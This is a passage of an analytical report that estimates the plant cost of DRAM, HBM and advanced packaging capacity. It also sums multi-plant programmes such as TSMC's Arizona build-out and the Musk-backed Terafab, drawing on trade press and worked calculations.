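| Yongin fab 1, building and tools | $100 billion | 360,000 WSPM | $0.28 billion |

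The third row is the easiest to misuse because it covers only the building. That figure is slightly higher than Tom's Hardware's minimum for a whole fab, so a reader could mistake it for the full price and understate the cost of capacity by almost 80%. The $15.1 billion in Yi's headline is even lower because it is only the amount SK hynix added to the construction budget in February.

The capacity figure looks sound. SK hynix can start about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month today, according to The Elec, so another 360,000 would raise its DRAM capacity by 65%. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix's record US IPO tests the AI trade's hottest corner* similarly expects the fab to add roughly 60% to the company's total capacity by 2030.

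The equipment figure is less certain. SK hynix expects to invest about 600 trillion won in the four Yongin fabs, including land and equipment. That averages 150 trillion won per fab, so Yi's projection may come from the same plan rather than a separate estimate. When SK hynix filed in July, its board had approved only the 31 trillion won for the first building. In 2024 the company estimated 120 trillion won for the whole cluster. It attributes the increase to inflation and to a rule change that allows up to 1.4 times as much floor area, but those can hardly explain a fivefold rise. The two totals probably include different amounts of equipment, and the later one may cover some replacement tools as well as the first set.

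SK hynix could afford the higher figure. Spending 120 trillion won on tools between early 2027 and mid-2030 would average about 34 trillion won a year, more than the 27.5 trillion won the company spent on all property, plant and equipment in 2025. But its sales reached 52.6 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026. If quarterly sales stayed at that level, its target of spending a mid-30s percentage of sales on capital projects would allow more than 70 trillion won a year.

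A partly equipped fab looks much more expensive per unit of capacity than a finished one. SK hynix budgeted 9.4 trillion won for the first phase of the Yongin building and 21.6 trillion won for the other five phases, an average of 4.3 trillion won each. Its first equipment orders cover only about 20,000 WSPM, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Starts Yongin Y1 Equipment Orders* (2026). At the projected price of equipment, those tools would cost 6.7 trillion won. Together, the tools and the first phase of the building would cost $10.7 billion, or $0.54 billion per 1,000 WSPM, nearly twice as much per 1,000 WSPM as the completed fab.

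SK hynix's board approved 35.2 trillion won for the second Yongin fab in August 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026). The fab's capacity has not been reported. The sum is probably another construction budget, since it is far below the average of 150 trillion won for a complete fab. It also covers a research centre, staff facilities and utilities.

Samsung's new plants at Pyeongtaek are harder to price. Asia Business Daily's *Differentiation from Existing Plants with the Introduction of the "Triple Fab"* gives an industry estimate of more than 60 trillion won ($40 billion) for P5, which will have six cleanrooms, compared with P4's four. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, citing Seoul Economic Daily, gives a combined cost of more than 160 trillion won for P5 and its twin, or about $53 billion each. If each plant matched Yongin's 360,000 WSPM,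 it would cost $0.11 billion to $0.15 billion per 1,000 WSPM.

The only capacity figure for P5 is much smaller. TrendForce reports that some observers expect Samsung to order equipment for 150,000 WSPM there in 2027. That capacity would raise the cost to $0.27 billion to $0.36 billion per 1,000 WSPM, but one year's orders may not fill the plant. Samsung may also install 2 nm logic lines in P5, which would make its average cost a poor guide to the cost of DRAM capacity. The range is consistent with SK hynix's figures but too wide to make the estimate more precise.

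Micron is building in Idaho, New York and Hiroshima. On its September 2026 earnings call, it forecast capital spending of about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half. Most of the increase will go on new buildings, to relieve a shortage that Micron expects to last into 2028 and beyond. The budget covers all of Micron's sites and products, including flash memory, and much of it pays for later capacity, so it can't be converted into a cost per 1,000 WSPM.

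Reasonable estimates for DRAM are $0.15 billion (low), $0.25 billion (central) and $0.4 billion (high) per 1,000 WSPM. The low figure is close to the minimum prices from Tom's Hardware and M15X. The central figure is a little below the cost of Yongin, whose total may include land and replacement tools. The high figure is for a plant in the United States. A plant like Yongin would cost $0.34 billion per 1,000 WSPM there if construction costs twice as much as in South Korea, and $0.48 billion if it costs four and a half times as much. Both ratios are approximations, because Exyte and TSMC gave them for the United States compared with Taiwan, not South Korea.

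### Why HBM needs more wafers

HBM starts on the same kind of wafer as ordinary DRAM. The manufacturer then makes thousands of vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, through each die, grinds the wafer thin, tests the dies and stacks them on a base die that links them to the processor. Each wafer yields less memory as a result, partly because the vias and the wide data connection take up area that could hold memory cells. Some dies also fail during thinning or testing, and a fault in one layer can ruin a stack of otherwise working dies.

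When SK hynix announced M15X in 2024, it said that HBM needed at least twice as much capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same output. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that entered volume production in 2026, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027.

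Faster memory and taller stacks both reduce output. Nvidia wants HBM4 to carry about 11 gigabits a second on each connection, and Chiam and colleagues report that suppliers struggle to reach this speed at acceptable yields. Google's and Amazon's newest AI chips are moving from stacks of eight DRAM dies to stacks of 12. If each die has a 98.5% chance of being added without a fault, 89% of eight-die stacks work (0.985 to the eighth power), but only 83% of 12-die stacks do.

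### From wafers to finished stacks

The number of stacks that a fab can supply each month is:

HBM stacks = wafer starts × dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack

If a fab starts 100,000 wafers a month, all for HBM, and each wafer holds roughly 500 dies measuring about 11 mm by 11 mm, the fab starts 50 million dies a month. If 85% of them work, it has 42.5 million good dies, enough for 3.54 million stacks of 12. With a stacking yield of 83%, it finishes about 2.94 million stacks. The die size and yields are illustrative, but the combined yield of 71% is close to the 70% that Tom's Hardware assumes for HBM. This calculation leaves out the base dies, which come from separate wafers.

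If each DRAM die holds 3 gigabytes, a stack holds 36, and the fab produces 106 million gigabytes of HBM a month. At a ratio of three to one, it could instead produce about 320 million gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If the ratio rose to four to one, its HBM output would fall to about 80 million gigabytes, or 2.2 million stacks. At the central rate, the fab costs $25 billion in either case, so the plant cost per stack would rise by a third.

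The ratio and the yields are alternative ways to calculate HBM output. Borecraft includes stacking losses among the reasons HBM needs three times the capacity, so dividing a fab's ordinary output by three and then taking off 30% for yield counts those losses twice. Tom's Hardware seems to make a similar mistake. It calculates that nine fabs could supply the HBM wafers Bernstein estimates Terafab needs, then applies a 70% yield to reach at least 12 fabs, although it describes Bernstein's wafer estimate as already allowing for yield. The three extra fabs add $60 billion to its total.

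### Pricing memory at logic rates

Bernstein used the same price and capacity for memory fabs as for logic fabs. Tom's Hardware objected that the capacity was too low for a DRAM fab and the price perhaps too high. At Bernstein's rate of $0.70 billion per 1,000 WSPM, the first Yongin fab would cost $252 billion, two and a half times the projected cost. It would cost $288 billion at the central rate for 2 nm logic.

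The mistake has a large effect on cost estimates for AI chips because the chips need so many memory wafers. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, or eight of the stacks in the example. Making a million B300s a year would therefore take eight million stacks, which require about 22,600 WSPM of DRAM capacity. That capacity would cost $5.6 billion at the central DRAM rate and $18 billion at the 2 nm logic rate.

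Even at the correct rate, the memory plant costs more than the logic plant. The million accelerators in the earlier example need about 4,200 WSPM of logic capacity, which would cost $2.5 billion at 3 nm or $3.4 billion at 2 nm. DRAM capacity costs less per wafer than logic capacity, but each accelerator in these examples needs more than five times as many wafers of DRAM as of logic.

### Counting a whole fab as HBM

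If the first Yongin fab used all 360,000 WSPM for HBM, it would produce about 128 million stacks a year at the example's yields. That would be enough to meet the whole world's demand for HBM in 2026, which figures from Chiam and colleagues imply is about 35 billion gigabits, or 120 million stacks.

The Yongin fab will also make ordinary DRAM, as most memory plants do. The same figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of the DRAM bits demanded in 2026. Because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, it takes 22% to 28% of the wafers. The share is probably higher at SK hynix, which had 56% of HBM revenue in the first quarter. If a third of Yongin's wafers were used for HBM, the fab would produce about 43 million stacks a year. Charging the fab's entire $100 billion cost to those stacks would triple the apparent plant cost of HBM, from about $780 to $2,350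 per stack of yearly output.

Some of the remaining wafers are also used for AI. Each Nvidia Vera processor, which runs alongside Rubin accelerators, comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as the previous generation. An estimate of the plant capacity needed to make memory for complete AI servers has to include this DRAM, using the output per wafer for ordinary DRAM.

The owner can change the split between HBM and ordinary DRAM, within the limits of its stacking capacity. Gartner, a market research firm cited in SK hynix's filing, found that HBM sold for more than five times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM in 2025. Since HBM needs about three times as many wafers per gigabyte, each wafer brought in roughly two thirds more revenue as HBM. But Gartner forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would almost triple in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so HBM prices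 would have to rise by about 80% over the same period for a wafer to bring in as much revenue either way. Chiam and colleagues expect AI chip designers to have to pay more than their current contract prices to persuade memory makers to move more wafers to HBM.

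## Estimating the cost of advanced packaging plants

Packaging costs the least per wafer of the three kinds of capacity. Tom's Hardware's analysis of Terafab puts a packaging plant at $2 billion to $3.5 billion per phase, about a tenth of its estimate for a logic fab phase, but doesn't give the packaging phase's wafer capacity. Amkor, an American company that packages chips for other firms, has plans for an Arizona plant that imply a cost of about $0.14 billion per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. That is a little over half the central estimate for DRAM and less than a fifth of the one for 2 nm logic.

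### What happens in a packaging plant

In the original version of CoWoS, TSMC etches deep holes in a blank silicon wafer, fills them with copper and prints several layers of wiring on top, making a sheet of interposers. It attaches the dies and HBM stacks to the sheet through thousands of tiny solder bumps and seals them in resin. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows and cuts the packages apart. The newer version used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaces the full sheet of silicon with small silicon bridges embedded in resin.

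The first of these steps use the same types of tool as a chip fab (etching, copper plating, lithography) in a cleanroom like that of an older fab, but the wiring is coarse enough for older lithography scanners. Equipment vendors quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) say CoWoS needs less capital per unit of capacity mainly because it doesn't use EUV. The later steps need grinders, die-placing machines and testers, and they tolerate more dust.

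Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate only where two dies meet. An EMIB line therefore has no interposer wafers to count, so its capacity can't be compared directly with that of a CoWoS line.

AMD's Ryzen X3D processors already use TSMC's 3D packaging method, SoIC, to place memory directly beneath the computing cores, according to TechPowerUp. The most advanced form of SoIC joins copper contacts without solder, so the surfaces have to be almost perfectly flat and one speck of dust can ruin a joint. A plant that does this needs polishing tools and a cleanroom closer to a logic fab's.

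Memory makers assemble HBM stacks in their own plants, using grinders, bonding machines and testers. This involves many more pieces than CoWoS does. For a B300 package, CoWoS joins two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, but those stacks contain 96 DRAM dies, in 12 layers each.

### Prices of announced plants

Two announced prices fall within the Tom's Hardware range. In 2023 TSMC planned to spend nearly NT$90 billion, or $2.87 billion, on a packaging plant at Tongluo in northern Taiwan (Wu and Lee, 2023, *Driven by AI boom, TSMC to invest $2.9 billion*). TechPowerUp reported that Intel committed $3.5 billion to equip its existing New Mexico site for advanced packaging, including 3D stacking. A new plant of the same size would presumably cost more.

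TSMC's largest packaging site is at Chiayi in southern Taiwan. Quartz (2026) reported that by July 2026 one plant there was in full production, a second was close to full production, and work had begun on two more. The government minister who announced the two new plants gave no cost or opening date, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*.

Tom's Hardware cites capacity estimates for three TSMC plants: more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at a converted display factory in Tainan by late 2026, about 12,000 SoIC wafers at one of the Chiayi plants and close to 10,000 at Zhunan. If each plant cost $3 billion, the cost per 1,000 wafers a month would range from under $80 million to about $300 million. A price per phase is therefore a poor guide to the cost of capacity unless the process is also known.

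Amkor's Arizona project is the most useful case because its cost and capacity come from the same plans. NIST's *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)* lists the original plan at $1.7 billion for 14,500 wafers a month. By March 2026 Amkor was planning two phases for $7 billion, and its chief executive said each would process around 25,000 wafers a month (MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Details $7B Arizona Expansion, Advanced Packaging Push Under New CEO*). In September Amkor (2026) raised the total to about $12 billion, for 93,000 square metres of cleanroom. It did not give a wafer capacity for the enlarged site, so the last row of the table assumes that capacity grows in line with cleanroom area.

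| Amkor's plan | Price | Capacity (wafers a month) | Cost per 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | $1.7 billion | 14,500 | $0.12 billion |
| Two phases, March 2026 | $7 billion | about 50,000 | $0.14 billion |
| Two larger phases, September 2026 | $12 billion | about 70,000 (scaled) | $0.17 billion |

The Next Web's *Amkor is taking its Arizona chip packaging campus to $12bn* reports that Amkor changed what it meant by a phase, so the latest increase of $5 billion should not be read as the price of phase 2. The earlier plan had about 70,000 square metres in two similar buildings, whereas phase 1 now has 33,000 and phase 2 has 60,000. Splitting the $12 billion in proportion to floor area gives $4.3 billion for phase 1 and $7.7 billion for phase 2, both above the top of the Tom's Hardware range.

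TSMC's budget sets an upper limit on the cost of CoWoS capacity. Advanced processes take 70% to 80% of the company's 2026 capital spending, which leaves $12 billion to $19 billion for packaging, older processes and everything else. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market reports that suggest TSMC will add about 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month that year. If all the remaining money went to that addition, each 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity would cost $0.17 billion to $0.27 billion. The true figure must be lower, because the same money also has to cover SoIC lines and specialty chips.

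Reasonable estimates for 2.5D packaging are $0.08 billion (low), $0.14 billion (central) and $0.25 billion (high) per 1,000 wafers a month of capacity. The low estimate is based on a $2 billion phase with the same capacity as one of Amkor's phases, and would suit an experienced company in Taiwan, where construction is cheaper. The central estimate is the middle of the three Amkor figures. The high estimate is near the limit implied by TSMC's budget, and is also a fair guess for 3D stacking.

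### Why the price per wafer can mislead

A packaging plant's output depends on package size, because fewer large packages fit on each wafer. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a standard scanner can print at once, 858 square millimetres. TSMC now makes interposers of up to 5.5 reticles and plans to reach 14 by 2028, enough for around ten computing dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to TrendForce. If the interposers are square, a 300 mm wafer holds ten at 5.5 reticles but only three at 14. If TSMC doubled its wafer capacity by 2028, it would still ship 40% fewer packages of the largest size than it can now, although each would hold about two and a half times as much silicon.

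Much of the loss comes from fitting large square interposers onto a round wafer. TSMC's CoPoS is meant to reduce it by replacing the wafer with a square panel. TrendForce cites an expected increase from four chips per wafer to between nine and 12 per panel of 310 by 310 mm. The lower figure matches interposers 100 mm square, since four fit on a wafer and nine on a panel. The panel has only 36% more area than the wafer, so the "more than five times the usable area" in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* must refer to a much larger panel. Once CoPoS lines open, capacity figures given in "wafers" will no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

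Packaging plants also do several kinds of work. Amkor's site will add solder bumps to wafers, test them, assemble packages and test the finished products. NIST's figures for the original plant include 3.7 million units a month as well as the 14,500 wafers. If every wafer carried interposers the size of a B300's, 15 to a wafer, the plant would produce only about 220,000 packages a month. Most of the units must therefore be much smaller products, which is plausible because Apple was the first and largest customer. Some of the $1.7 billion therefore pays for lines that will never handle AI chips, and the same is probably true of the larger plans.

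TrendForce (2025) reported plans for eight phases at Chiayi, divided among SoIC, CoPoS and a third process, a wafer-level method for joining several chips. An average cost for the whole site would not accurately represent the cost of any of the three processes.

### From packages per wafer to cost per accelerator

The plant cost of packaging an accelerator depends on three numbers:

capital cost per accelerator of yearly output = capital cost per wafer of monthly capacity ÷ (12 × packages per wafer × packaging yield)

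For a B300, 15 packages per wafer is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's method is to lay out the dies and memory stacks, estimate the size of the interposer and count how many interposers fit on a wafer. Two logic dies close to the reticle limit and eight HBM stacks, each 11 mm square, cover about 2,700 square millimetres, and the gaps between them bring the interposer to around 3,000. The yield can be set at 98%, a level TSMC has passed according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). The central estimate of the plant's cost is $140,000 per wafer of monthly capacity.

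The plant cost is $140,000 ÷ (12 × 15 × 0.98), or about $790, for each accelerator of annual capacity. The low and high estimates give $450 and $1,400. A drop in yield from 98% to 95% adds only about $30, although it also wastes more logic dies and memory. A company that wants a million B300s a year needs packaging capacity of 5,700 wafers a month, which costs $0.8 billion. If the plant runs at full capacity for five years, its cost comes to about $160 for each accelerator it makes.

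The plant cost rises to almost $3,000 per accelerator with four packages per wafer. Most of the increase comes from the interposer being more than three times as large. The cost per square millimetre rises by only an eighth.

Prices for CoWoS wafers support an estimate of this size. Spread over five years, the central figure comes to about $2,300 of plant cost per wafer. TrendForce cites a selling price of around $10,000 a wafer, and Epoch AI assumes $12,000 for the older version of CoWoS and $17,000 for the Blackwell version. Plant cost would then be 14% to 23% of the price, compared with almost half for a 3 nm wafer on the same basis. This fits TrendForce's description of low depreciation as a strength of the packaging business.

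The calculation leaves out HBM assembly. If stacking cost as much per DRAM wafer as CoWoS does per interposer wafer, the 22,600 DRAM wafers a month needed for a million B300s would require another $3.2 billion of plant, four times the cost of the CoWoS capacity. This assumption is crude, since HBM lines make no interposers but handle far more dies. Even at half that cost, a budget that covered only CoWoS would leave out most of the spending on packaging plants.

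### How CoWoS capacity has grown

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and the trade press. The figures up to 2025 are ranges that Epoch AI collected.

| Date | CoWoS capacity at TSMC (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–130,000 |
| 2027 (forecast) | at least 200,000 |
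| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 |

The 2026 forecast is from Morgan Stanley, which raised it from 100,000 wafers a month (iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*). The 2028 plan comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of Taiwanese reporting. Earlier forecasts were much too low. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC to have capacity for only 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

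TSMC's statements fit the table. It told customers in 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow by 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, 200,000 in 2027 implies about 11,000 in 2022. TrendForce reported growth of "about 80% from 2022 to 2027", but seems to have mistakenly left out the words "a year".

### Why cheap capacity can be scarce

At the central estimate, packaging capacity for the 70,000 wafers a month due in 2027 would cost about $10 billion, around a sixth of TSMC's capital spending in 2026. Customers are also willing to help pay, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia prepaid Amkor $1.5 billion in July 2026 for future capacity. They have good reason to help, because finishing a million B300s a year requires $0.8 billion of packaging plant, and without it about $8 billion of logic and memory capacity would be wasted.

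The shortage began because few products needed CoWoS before the AI boom, so AI chip designers had hardly any other customers to outbid. Epoch AI estimates that four AI chip designers used 98% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to between 83% and 86% over the rest of 2025 as TSMC expanded.

Toolmakers then had to keep up with plans that kept changing. In *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year*, TrendForce quotes a TSMC executive as saying that the company's need for equipment had almost doubled between the end of 2025 and July 2026. Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging tools that summer, while suppliers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders. Substrates and packaging materials were also in short supply, according to I-Connect007, so a finished line could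 still sit partly idle.

TSMC also had a weaker incentive to build ahead of demand because packaging earns lower margins than the company's average. That may be changing. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a price increase that TSMC was reportedly considering in October 2026 but had not confirmed.

Other companies have taken some of the overflow. TrendForce (2026) cites estimates that outside packaging firms would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that the gap between supply and demand would narrow from 20% in June to 10% by the end of the year. Zeng (2026) names ASE, the largest of these firms, as a main beneficiary. TSMC's chief executive still called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, 3 nm and 2 nm wafers were also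 in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

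## Adding up programmes of many plants

TSMC has promised to spend $265 billion in Arizona, and Elon Musk's companies may spend as much as $119 billion on Terafab in Texas. Each programme combines several kinds of plant that will open years apart. Before using such a total in a forecast, an estimator has to work out which plants it covers and when the company will spend the money.

### From an announcement to a yearly budget

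Adding up a programme of many plants starts with a list of phases that gives each one's type, capacity, price and opening date. When a company raises a running total, only the increase goes on the list. Research centres get a separate line because they cost money but add no production capacity. The list leaves out capital injections, board approvals and subsidies because they authorise or pay for plants already on it.

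The next step is to spread each phase's cost over the years of construction. For example, a company might plan eight phases at $25 billion each and pay 10% of each phase's price in its first year, 20% in the second, 40% in the third and 30% in the fourth. These shares are invented, but they reflect the usual order of work, with the building first and most of the tools later. The table shows yearly spending in billions of dollars if the company starts one or two phases a year.

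| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One start a year | 2.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Two starts a year | 5 | 15 | 35 | 50 | 45 | 35 | 15 | – | – | – | – |

Both programmes cost $200 billion, but the faster one needs twice as much money in its peak year. In either case the company spends for at least three years before the first phase produces anything.

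### TSMC in Arizona

Subtracting each of TSMC's Arizona totals from the next gives the amount it added and the plants that went with it.

| Announced | Increase | Plants added |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | first fab |
| 2022 | $28 billion | second fab |
| 2024 | over $25 billion | third fab |
| 2025 | $100 billion | three fabs, two packaging plants, a research centre |
| July 2026 | $100 billion | "four or more" plants |

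The number of logic fabs among the four plants in the last increase is unclear. C.C. Wei confirmed on TSMC's July earnings call that the four include packaging plants. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) counts them all as logic fabs when it says the site could eventually have ten fabs and two packaging plants. If two of the four are for packaging, the site will have eight logic fabs and four packaging plants.

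Dividing $265 billion by 12 plants gives $22 billion each, which is too low for a logic fab because the average includes packaging plants. Suppose each packaging plant costs $5 billion, close to the cheaper of Amkor's two phases in Arizona, and the research centre also costs $5 billion, which is a guess. The logic fabs would then average $25 billion if they make up ten of the 12 plants, and $30 billion if they make up eight.

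Both results are consistent with the estimated cost of a single phase. At the earlier estimate of $1.0 billion per 1,000 WSPM for American capacity, $25 billion to $30 billion buys a phase of 25,000 to 30,000 WSPM, and TSMC planned 30,000 for its second Arizona phase. The estimate came from Taiwanese costs plus a premium for American construction, so the Arizona total is a reasonably independent check on it. Whichever count is right, the programme would pay for roughly 250,000 WSPM of logic capacity, almost three times what TSMC is likely to have at 2 nm at the end of 2026.

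The 2025 increase also fits well on its own. Subtracting the packaging plants and the research centre leaves $85 billion for three fabs, or about $28 billion each.

The 2026 increase is harder to explain. If it pays for two logic fabs and two packaging plants, each logic fab costs $45 billion, far more than a normal phase. If it pays for three logic fabs and one packaging plant, each logic fab costs about $32 billion. TechSpot says a 2 nm fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion and concludes that $100 billion is enough for roughly four. That is true only if each costs about $25 billion, and it leaves nothing for packaging. Most likely, either TSMC will build more than four plants (Wei did say "or more") or it has budgeted for higher prices. Wei said on the same call that TSMC was now buying tools at inflated prices.

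Any schedule for this spending is mostly guesswork, because Wei declined to give a firm one and said the pace would depend on customers' demand. 黃 (2026) reports in *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* that TSMC has finished building the second fab and expects production there in the third quarter of 2027. Taiwan's government had cleared $44 billion of American investment by September. If that roughly matches what TSMC has spent in Arizona so far, about $221 billion remains. TSMC would have to spend $37 billion a year, or about 60% of its 2026 capital spending, to finish by the end of 2032, or $22 billion a year to finish by the end of 2036.

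TSMC also has to pay for its plants in Asia. Wei said the company was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan "over the next several years", but gave no price. If seven were logic phases of 25,000 WSPM at the Taiwanese rate of $0.6 billion per 1,000 WSPM, and six were packaging plants at $3 billion each, the 13 would cost about $123 billion. Wei separately listed three new 3 nm fabs, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. The Taiwanese one is probably among the 13, and the Arizona one is probably that site's second fab, so only the Japanese fab should be added to the Taiwan and Arizona programmes.

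### Terafab

Sources give four different costs for Terafab. Press reports put it at $20 billion to $25 billion when Musk announced it in March 2026. The SpaceX filing mentioned earlier gives $55 billion for the initial phases. In August, SpaceX and Tesla put the first stage at $16.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Alex (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*, an article on a local news site in North Carolina, gives $119 billion for the expanded project. The first stage is almost certainly part of the initial phases, and the initial phases part of the expanded project, so adding the last three figures to get $191 billion would count some of the spending more than once.

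The August figure is smaller than the March one, but the two may cover different sites, so the difference doesn't show that Musk has cut the project. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026) describes Terafab as a two-site effort. The $16.8 billion is for a complex in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, while construction began in April at Tesla's existing campus in Austin. The $16.8 billion may therefore exclude the cost of the Austin site.

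Terafab's budget has to be divided among all three kinds of plant. The earlier examples give a rough guide. A million accelerators a year, each similar to Nvidia's B300, need about 4,200 WSPM of logic, 22,600 WSPM of DRAM and 5,700 wafers a month of packaging. At the high estimates for each kind of plant, which suit a newcomer, this capacity costs:

$6.3 billion + $9.0 billion + $1.4 billion = about $16.8 billion

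By coincidence, that is also the price of Terafab's first stage. At the lower rates that an experienced company might achieve in the United States ($1.0 billion per 1,000 WSPM for logic, $0.34 billion for DRAM and $0.14 billion for packaging), the same capacity would cost $12.7 billion. The ranges in the table use these two sets of rates.

| Budget | Logic capacity, if it paid for nothing else | Accelerators a year, with memory and packaging |
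|---|---|---|
| $16.8 billion | 11,000–17,000 WSPM | 1.0–1.3 million |
| $20–25 billion | 13,000–25,000 WSPM | 1.2–2.0 million |
| $55 billion | 37,000–55,000 WSPM | 3.3–4.3 million |
| $119 billion | 79,000–119,000 WSPM | 7.1–9.4 million |

Including the plant needed to stack HBM would reduce the accelerator figures by about a fifth. But Terafab will make some of its chips for Tesla's robots and cars, which need much less memory than a data centre accelerator, so the number of chips could be far higher. Terafab also plans to use Intel's 14A process, a generation beyond the 2 nm processes behind these rates, and the tools for 14A may cost more.

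The first $16.8 billion is too little for a normal-sized start in both logic and memory. A logic phase of 20,000 WSPM alone would cost $30 billion at the newcomer's rate and $20 billion at the lower rate. The first stage is therefore more likely to be a small production line, or a large building with only some of its tools, than a complete fab.

Even $119 billion would pay for only a small part of the planned campus. SpaceX and Tesla want more than 100 million square feet (9.3 million square metres) of manufacturing space. Exyte's example of a large fab had 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and cost more than $20 billion. At that price, $119 billion would buy about six fabs with 240,000 square metres of cleanroom in total, less than 3% of the planned space. Offices, utilities and the floors above and below the cleanrooms take up much of any fab, but they can't account for most of the difference.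 The planned space seems to be meant for the companies' eventual goal of making a terawatt of chips a year, for which they have given no date.

Terafab's owners have not committed to most of this spending. SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and still have to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending, according to a SpaceX filing cited in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (Zhang, 2026). Texas has offered a grant of $30 million, less than 0.2% of the cost of the first stage. Alex reports a target of 2027 for test chips, which would be very fast for a new complex unless the Austin site makes them.

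Intel joined the project in April, and SpaceX expects Intel to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and packaging. *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), on the small Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that Terafab will license Intel's 14A process while Musk's team builds and runs the plant. It also reports that Terafab has begun ordering tools from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. A licence would spare Terafab most of the cost of developing a process, but its staff would still have to learn to run 14A at a good yield.

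TSMC's role was still undecided in mid-October. On October 7 Musk said his own companies would run Terafab and TSMC would at most rent some of the space. Eight days later Wei confirmed the talks and said any arrangement was possible, "but the fab has to be run by TSMC". The two positions are compatible if TSMC runs only the part it leases. TSMC's experience could then bring the cost of that part closer to the lower rate, but the chips made there would probably go to TSMC's customers as well as Musk's companies.

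A lease would also make it easy to count the same plant twice. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) reports that TSMC is considering its own expansion in Texas. TSMC has announced no amount or site. If it rented a building at Terafab and installed its own tools, the building would belong in Terafab's total and the tools in TSMC's.

### What the chipmakers spend in a year

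TSMC now plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, up from the $52 billion to $56 billion it planned in January. Wei attributed the increase mainly to rising demand and secondly to higher tool prices. Because of the higher prices, capacity will grow by less than the extra spending suggests. The company's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said spending over the next three years would be "even more significantly higher" than over the past three.

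The latest comparable figures for the other large chipmakers cover different periods, so adding them would not give a total for one year. The Korean figures are converted at 1,500 won to the dollar.

| Company | Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2026, planned | $60–64 billion |
| Micron | year to August 2027, planned | over $50 billion |
| Samsung, chip division | 2025, planned | about $27 billion |
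| SK hynix | 2025, actual | about $18 billion |
| Intel | 2025, planned | about $18 billion |

The 2025 figures are poor guides to the next few years, at least for memory. If SK hynix's sales stayed at the level of early 2026, it could spend more than two and a half times what it spent in 2025 and still be within its spending target. Samsung has also benefited from the rise in memory prices. By contrast, if Terafab licenses Intel's 14A process and pays for its own plant, the process could be used for much more production without a matching rise in Intel's own spending.

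TSMC's board approved $146.6 billion in 2026, much more than the company spends in a year, because the approvals cover several years of work. In the second quarter, for example, the board approved $31.3 billion while the company spent $15.7 billion.

TSMC's board approvals are not instalments of the year's budget. 3DTested's *TSMC's board approves USD45 billion spending package on new fabs* described the $45 billion approved in February as part of the plan for 2026, with the rest to follow at a later meeting. That would have left only $7 billion to $11 billion to approve, but the board went on to approve another $102 billion.

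The gap between approvals and planned spending has widened. The same article lists four approvals in 2025 totalling $68 billion, while TSMC planned to spend $40 billion to $42 billion that year, according to a transcript published by Futu (2025). Approvals were about 1.7 times planned spending in 2025 and 2.4 times in 2026. Over the two years, TSMC's board approved about $112 billion more than the company expected to spend. Analysts expect TSMC to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027, so the excess would cover all of that year and part of 2028.

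Approvals are therefore an early but imprecise sign of spending on new capacity, because some of the money goes on research and leases. Capital injections, which appear in the same board resolutions, are even less useful because they can be unrelated to building fabs. In February, for example, the board approved an injection of up to $30 billion into its subsidiary TSMC Global to reduce the cost of currency hedging.

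### World spending on fab equipment

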